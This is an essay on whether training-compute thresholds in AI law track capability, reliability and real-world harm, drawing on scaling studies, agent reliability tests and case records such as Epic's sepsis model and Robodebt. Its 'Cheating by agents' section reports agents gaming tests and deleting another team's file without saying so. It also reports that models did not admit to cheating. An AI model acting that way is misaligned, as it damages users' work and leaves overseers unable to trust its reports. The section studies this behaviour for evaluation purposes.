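The 32% figure probably understates the relation between compute and capability. Much of the sample consists of variants fine-tuned from a smaller number of base models. Where the researchers had no separate training data count for a variant, they used its base model's count, so compute could not explain why one such variant did better than another from the same base model. On the other hand, the compute figures for large proprietary models are guesses by outsiders. When the researchers left those models out, compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

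Models trained with similar compute differed widely in capability. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile, after allowing for developer and release period. For mathematics, the ratio was 186. At the ratio of 41, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would match an inefficient one trained with 10^26, yet it would fall below the compute thresholds of both the EU and the American states.

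A regulator may care less about the typical model than about the best performance anyone can get from a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this upper limit from several thousand models. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below at each level of compute, then checked the curve against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, new models kept exceeding the earlier limit.

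This is some of the best evidence for using compute as a filter. If the limit for a dangerous ability did not change over time, a regulator could safely ignore models far below it. But the curves had an average error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not use compute, so knowing a model's compute helped less than one might expect. Those averages come from open models released up to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more, some released as late as March 2026, and describe the limit in mathematics as still moving.

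### Algorithmic efficiency

As algorithmic efficiency improves, models need less training compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold starts to miss models that it would once have covered.

Hooker's 2024 paper illustrated this with small models that outperformed much larger ones. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of 2023, with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Hooker also charted a public leaderboard on which a growing number of small models beat large ones. The saving in compute was smaller than the difference in parameters, though, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used only 3.5 trillion. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Meta used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large saving in a year.

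Newer figures support the same conclusion. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied. With smaller developers included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, claims about eight times the efficiency of the next-best model in its comparison, by a measure the developer devised.

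The best-known estimate of the average rate dates from 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes it as a halving of the required compute about every eight months. To go from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the requirement has to halve log2(10), or 3.32, times:

8 months × 3.32 ≈ 27 months

So a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would need only 10^25 a little over two years later. More recent estimates put the decline in required compute at a faster rate, with Ho and colleagues estimating about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho, who worked on both earlier estimates, gave a best guess of tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median estimate of sixteenfold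 a year, lower than the figure in its title.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |

President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the 2024 estimate were right, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at that time would need about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026. On Epoch AI's best guess, it would need about 7 × 10^22, less than a thousandth of the original amount.

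The exact numbers deserve little weight. Ho's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the tenfold fall could take from seven months to more than three years. Ho admits having assumed in earlier work that every laboratory had equally good methods. That assumption is plainly false, and Ho reports a criticism that it could have made the estimated rate up to nine times too high. The estimates also rely on benchmark scores, and developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work.

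The average may also hide a difference between large and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, and that it would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 if the trend continued. New methods would then help large developers most, and small developers would catch up more slowly than the average suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the last figure is an extrapolation to 100,000 times more compute than they used.

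Small developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so a distilled model can look very efficient even though it depended on an expensive model that someone else had already trained. A compute threshold might therefore cover the larger model but not the one distilled from it.

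These estimates mostly use models from 2025 or earlier, and progress appears to have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under an ordinary scaling law, such a change would require an enormous increase in compute, so better methods probably contributed, but loss figures alone can't show how much.

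Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on which danger the law is meant to address. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as developers need less compute to reach that level. The threshold has to rise with the largest training runs if the main concern is whatever the newest models can do that no earlier model could.

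### Training after the first stage

Scaling laws describe pre-training, but developers now get much of a model's ability from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not reflect this stage. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories use loss to agree on limits for AI development.

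oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models. A lower loss is better, as is a higher score on the capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the best loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with about the same loss. Among these models, the second link in Heim and Koessler's chain, from loss to capability, is weak.

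A law can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, as the three American state laws do, whereas pre-training loss leaves out this stage. But total compute still won't be closely related to capability if each operation improves the model more in one stage than in another. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought an improvement equivalent to a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on two benchmarks of science and mathematics.

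Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability at the scale of the legal thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on the later training of a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high setting on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considered this reversal temporary and expected GPT-6 to need more compute again.

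### Inference compute

A reasoning model can improve its answers by using more inference compute, the computing power used to produce an answer. The user may let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Neither changes the model's training compute, so the same amount of training compute can correspond to several levels of capability.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability with a weighted sum:

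capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If training compute and the compute used for each answer had equal weight, a developer could offset a hundredfold cut in the first with a hundredfold increase in the second. In practice, the weights vary by task. Making many attempts works well for a computer program, which either passes its tests or doesn't, but less well for a legal opinion, because someone has to recognise the best attempt.

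Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. Ansari concludes that the claim that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier". Defenders of thresholds can accept this, since they treat compute only as a rough guide. Ansari also accepts that thresholds are useful for a first screening.

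Cost limits how far developers can substitute inference compute for training compute. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model answers. A model that needs a hundred times as much compute per answer would be expensive to run for millions of people, but the cost matters much less to someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

Inference compute also limits what the statistics can show about current models. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. They report that including the ten reasoning models in their data would have made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though compute would still have been the largest factor. Denain left out many of the best models, including o1, for lack of compute estimates. The clearest evidence that compute tracks capability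 therefore comes mostly from non-reasoning models, which no longer lead the field.

### Anthropic's disclosure and Sacks's estimate

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, but Anthropic partly did so in December 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. He said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). These included some that had advanced the frontier of capability, and some had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms but stressed that compute remains essential to AI research.

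McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026). If so, these models fall below the American threshold even under the broad state definition, and the threshold misses models at the frontier of capability as well as small, specialised ones.

A few days earlier David Sacks, by then a former adviser to President Trump, had suggested a much higher figure while arguing against a proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) describes that cutoff as about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

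Both statements could be true. McCandlish spoke of most Claude models, so the largest could have used far more than 10^26, and Sacks may have meant only the largest models. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26.

Neither statement gives enough detail to settle the matter. McCandlish did not name the models below 10^26 or give a number for any of them. The report of Sacks's remarks also names no models and gives no source or method for the 10^27 figure. Neither account specifies the numerical precision of the operations, which matters because chips can do many more low-precision operations than high-precision ones in the same time. It is also unclear whether the totals include compute used to generate training data or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned.

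Anthropic could benefit from the disclosure, since customers and investors like an efficient company. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside, and said that Anthropic supported a lower threshold even though it might affect Anthropic more than most developers.

If McCandlish is right, outside estimates of training compute need more caution. Nesov previously estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks some Opus models probably used less than 10^26. Researchers who infer compute from benchmark scores will tend to overestimate it for models from efficient developers. They will also make compute and capability look more closely related than they are, because their compute estimates are partly based on capability.

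### Models near the cutoff

A proxy can rank models well overall and still be unreliable near a cutoff. The figures from Mertens and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by its efficiency. Suppose also that efficiency has no connection with size and varies as much as it did among the major developers' models, along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One can then work out how often the model with less compute would be the more capable of two:

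| Smaller training run | Larger training run | Chance that the model with less compute is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^26 | less than 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^25 | 10^26 | about 1 in 8 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | about 1 in 4 |

A model trained with very little compute would almost never be more capable than one trained with a huge amount. But for the two models in the last row, which fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold, the law would cover the less capable one and miss the more capable one about a quarter of the time. The true rate could be higher or lower, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how much their efficiency varies.

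The correlation also depends on the range of models sampled. On the same assumptions, compute and capability would correlate at about 0.8 across a sample as varied as the one Mertens and colleagues studied, but at only about 0.4 among models within a tenfold range of compute. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own benchmark correlations depend heavily on which models people have tested. A high correlation across all language models is therefore weak evidence for any particular compute threshold in a statute.

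Lowering the threshold would catch more of the capable models just below it, but it would also cause more false alarms and create a new group of borderline models around the new threshold.

General capability is also an imperfect guide to any one skill. Epoch AI found that correlations between individual benchmarks and its overall capability index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. The state laws focus on a few dangerous abilities, such as expert-level help with weapons, and a specialised model could be strong in one of these with only an ordinary overall score.

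None of these studies measures the harm that systems cause in use. They cover language models that researchers have put through standard tests such as MMLU-Pro, so they leave out the software Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Controlled tests are needed to answer the separate question of whether larger models make fewer mistakes than smaller ones on the same task.

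## Controlled tests of reliability and of small models

A benchmark score is an average, so a model with a high score can still make random mistakes, answer differently when someone rewords a question, or be wrong in ways its users don't notice. Researchers have therefore tested separately whether larger or more capable models are also more reliable. They have done less work on whether models far below the legal thresholds can already enable serious harm.

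### Wrong answers from larger models

The best-known early test is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers gave 32 language models five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions and reorganising information such as a schedule. They worded each kind of task in 15 ways and classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer refuses, hedges or fails to address the question.

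Most benchmarks count "I don't know" as a failure, but that answer is much safer for a user than a plausible mistake. Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids answering 40 and gets 20 wrong. A larger one answers 65 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. The larger model is more capable, but it misleads a trusting user 30 times instead of 20.

Zhou and colleagues found that larger models gave more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers did not fall as training compute grew. Among models that had only been pre-trained, that share rose considerably. Larger models guessed more and avoided fewer questions, and GPT-4 almost never avoided one.

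Errors also persisted on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it answered the easier science questions almost perfectly. None of Meta's LLaMA models answered 60% of questions correctly even at the easiest level. Errors on easy questions are a problem because someone who has seen a model correctly add two 50-digit numbers is likely to trust it with 3913 + 92.

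In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' answers were right. The volunteers reliably caught errors only in easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple. They often accepted wrong answers even to questions they recognised as hard. An employer can't assume that staff who check a model's output will notice its mistakes.

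This is one of the few reliability studies in which the training compute of most of the models is publicly known. Those known figures range from 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP for the smallest GPT-3 model to 8.1 × 10^23 for LLaMA 2 70B. OpenAI had not disclosed the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers left those models out of their analysis of compute. The EU's threshold is about 12 times the largest known training run, and the American threshold is more than 120 times that run. Most of the "larger" models in the title have therefore never been covered by any compute threshold.

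Compute was also only part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models, each with one version that had only been pre-trained and one that its developer had also trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. The researchers point out that developers had usually penalised hedging at this stage, and suggest that developers could train models to hold back when appropriate. But instruction training and greater size both made answers steadier when the wording of a question changed. The study did not include reasoning models or models that use outside tools, so its results mainly describe an earlier generation.

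### Consistency of AI agents

Newer research is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team, all at Princeton, includes Kapoor and Narayanan, so two public critics of compute thresholds helped choose the measures.

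The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults in the agent's tools. They also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

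They divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated attempts, and robustness means coping with changes in wording or conditions. Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, concerns how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the violations are. For consistency of results, they use this formula:

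consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both succeed on 60% of attempts. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second.

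Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency was low for every model, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence of dependable performance. An agent with a 60% chance of completing a task will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 99% of the time, but will succeed in all five only 8% of the time.

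Other aspects of reliability did improve. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, and each company's most capable models followed the rules best. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared models by size. Larger models were generally more robust, better at judging their own confidence and less likely to break rules. But smaller models were often at least as consistent, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always choose the same one. The three companies have not published the training compute of these models, so the comparison uses product tiers, such as Anthropic's small Haiku and large Opus models. It therefore can't show how reliability changes at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

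High consistency has little value if a system is consistently wrong. A simple fraud detector that flags the same honest claimant every time would score 1 for consistency. The overall reliability score also leaves out safety, where newer models made some of their clearest gains. The researchers had a good reason to exclude it, since an average can hide rare but severe failures, but including it would probably show faster progress.

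Faults in the benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. Agents were noticeably more predictable on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but they say current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. By their formula, an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts at every task has a consistency of 0.96, and one that succeeds on 90% has only 0.64. Greater capability may therefore make agents reliable on simple tasks but not on the harder ones that companies are only starting to give them.

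*Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 medical-education study, found a similar gap between accuracy and reliability. It ran twelve models three times each on the task of helping to administer an assessment. Most were highly accurate whenever they finished, but several that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. The paper also cites a re-evaluation of leading models. In 83% of cases, ranking those models by a single run instead of by the majority result of three runs reversed the order of at least one pair.

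### Cheating by agents

An agent can also appear to complete a task without doing what its user wanted, for example by tampering with the test that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. "Cheating" does not necessarily imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

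Gray Swan has tested 20 models. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
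| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, although Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. OpenAI's flagship Astra and its cheaper Sol had almost the same rate, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than model size. This inference is tentative because outsiders can only guess how much compute went into the models in the table. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could even fall on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP.

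The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters without breaking the rules. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the details of training have a large influence on the rate.

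The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The three OpenAI models are too close to rank, because chance alone could easily produce the gap of 2.7 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

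The setting can change the rate far more than that. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully. In networks of 256 agents, it was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on the setting as well as the model. They also mean that a company can't expect a rate from Gray Swan's scenarios to hold in its own office.

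### Reliability rules for large models

In the experiments, some aspects of reliability improve with model size, but consistency often doesn't, and cheating has no clear relation to capability. These results don't support writing reliability rules for small systems and leaving the everyday errors of large ones to their developers, which would be reasonable if reliability rose steadily with training compute. An employer who replaces a small résumé screener with a frontier model should therefore face the same reliability duties as before.

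This supports the critics' claim that compute is a poor guide to error rates. It also weakens their complaint that thresholds cover harmless large models, since a large model can do harm in the same everyday jobs as a small one. But a compute threshold would help people affected by those errors only if the duties it triggered covered reliability.

Cheating is a problem for compute thresholds even if, as defenders can reply, they were never meant to measure reliability. Heim and Koessler's argument for thresholds as a first filter relies on later tests to show which large models are dangerous, and AISI warns that a model that cheats can appear more capable than it is. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, which slows their work. They can't rely on asking the model what it did, because models did not consistently admit to cheating and described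 it as wrong less than half the time. The first-filter approach therefore needs regulators with enough staff and time to check how a model got its results.

### Small models and misuse

The critics' case mostly concerns small systems that fail. A small model that works well could also cause harm if criminals use it. This is more awkward for defenders of thresholds because they chose misuse as one of their main concerns.

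In *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on ordinary computers. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation. Reaching even the EU's threshold would take about 56 trillion tokens.

Puri first collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The sizes needed for four other scores, from 30% to 50%, also fell significantly.

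The tenfold figure refers to parameters, which largely determine what hardware a model needs to run. Training compute did not necessarily fall tenfold, because developers often train small models on more data to compensate for their size. Puri ranked the models that beat a given score from smallest to largest and took the size a quarter of the way up the list, so the result depends partly on how many small models people uploaded. The paper dates from January 2026, but Puri consulted many of its online sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then.

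Puri then estimated the computing power needed to run several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, deepfakes and fraud with cloned voices. He based the scale of each campaign on a past case and divided the campaign into pieces of text, images and audio to generate. He measured the computing power needed for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions to get a range for the whole campaign. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip would be enough for most of the estimates, and ten V100s would be enough for even the highest.

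This part of the study measured the cost of producing content, and nobody ran a campaign or tried to deceive anyone. Puri acknowledges that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully. As evidence that they might, he cites experiments with human participants. In one, by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group and about as persuasive as many larger models. Training one model of that size, LLaMA 2 7B, took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

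Lawmakers couldn't easily deal with these campaigns by lowering compute limits. Puri also measured the computing power needed for legitimate work, including protein research, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation software, and each example needed more than any of the campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also restrict ordinary business and research. This comparison applies more directly to controls on chip access than to training-compute thresholds.

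Thresholds would fail by their defenders' own standard if small models could help cause the catastrophes that frontier laws address. Puri's results do not show that they can. A deepfake can ruin someone's life and a fraud can bankrupt a company, but neither would normally count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws. Puri mentions that designing a deadly pathogen might need little computing power, but did not test whether a small model could help with it. The most relevant experiment would compare how much models above and below a threshold actually help with such a task under controlled conditions.

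A use trigger would not solve the problem even if there were strong evidence that small models were dangerous in this way, because a criminal can download a model and tell nobody. Puri instead discusses testing models for dangerous abilities, building AI systems that detect attacks, and helping society become more resilient, and he describes practical problems with each. He also thinks limits on compute can still help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

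### Laboratory errors and real harm

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and conditions. No real passenger lost money when an agent in the airline simulation got a refund wrong. In a real workplace, an agent may have to deal with old records and unclear instructions that no benchmark includes, but it may have a colleague who notices its mistakes.

Human checking can reverse how two agents rank on reliability. Suppose the cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra carried over to the workplace. If an engineer reviewed everything Fable did and caught nine out of ten cheats, about 0.4% of its runs would end in an undetected cheat, compared with 0.8% for Astra working unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's independence. In their example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the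 time but fails unpredictably could help a person who checks its work, but it would not be fit to work alone.

User reports give some idea of how serious such failures are outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible and 3.4%, or 121, severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't give a failure rate because the total number of tasks agents completed is unknown. They also come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers discuss their tools. A benefit claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud detector is unlikely to post there and may not know that software was involved.

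## Case records of harm from small deployed systems

The best evidence about faulty software outside the laboratory comes from hospital studies, official inquiries and court files. Critics of compute thresholds rely heavily on this evidence because it concerns real patients, benefit claimants and suspects. The best-documented systems did harm while using very little computing power, though the software was seldom the only thing that went wrong.

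### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018, the health-records company Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

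Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that it scored a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, which pooled several outside studies and found 0.65.

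Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. But Singh also said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The Michigan study doesn't show that the model injured anyone. Doctors have other ways to notice sepsis, and the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. But it raised 38 alerts for every such patient it flagged, and staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

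Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. They also had to exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores that early. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

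### Two benefit systems

The Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they developed it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who had no information about why they had scored so highly.

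A high score immediately stopped a family's payments. A civil servant could then label the parents as fraudsters, however minor their mistake. A missing signature was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything the family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. Parents with the fraud label who owed more than €3,000 couldn't repay in instalments. When parents asked what they had done wrong, the authorities refused to explain. Officials had to recover enough money to pay for the fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue doubtful cases.

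The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and children, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received compensation. In May 2026, a commission warned that data-driven fraud profiling could discriminate and urged a halt to it, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

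Van der Geest, who uses this case against compute thresholds, writes that the algorithm "devastated lives across the country". Amnesty International more cautiously describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Officials did some of the profiling without it. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they searched their database and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

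Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no trained model. It compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns, as The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* explains. It spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden A$1,000 during each fortnight on benefits.

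The government wrongly claimed almost A$2 billion from about 450,000 people in this way, according to Information Age. A royal commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in InDaily Queensland's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and victims received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. The victims' lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Victims who chose to have their losses assessed individually will not be paid until at least mid-2028.

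### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition software to compare an image of a suspect with a database of photographs and find similar faces. Most or all of the people it finds are not the suspect. If the software has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching any given person, a search of 10 million people will produce about ten wrong matches.

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people, most of them Black, whom American police wrongly arrested after false facial recognition matches. By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15. One of them is Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother whom police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked to bank fraud. According to Tech Newsday's *Woman jailed after facial recognition links her to crimes she didn't commit* (2026), she was arrested in July 2025 and spent nearly six months in jail before records proved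 she had been far away at the time of the crimes.

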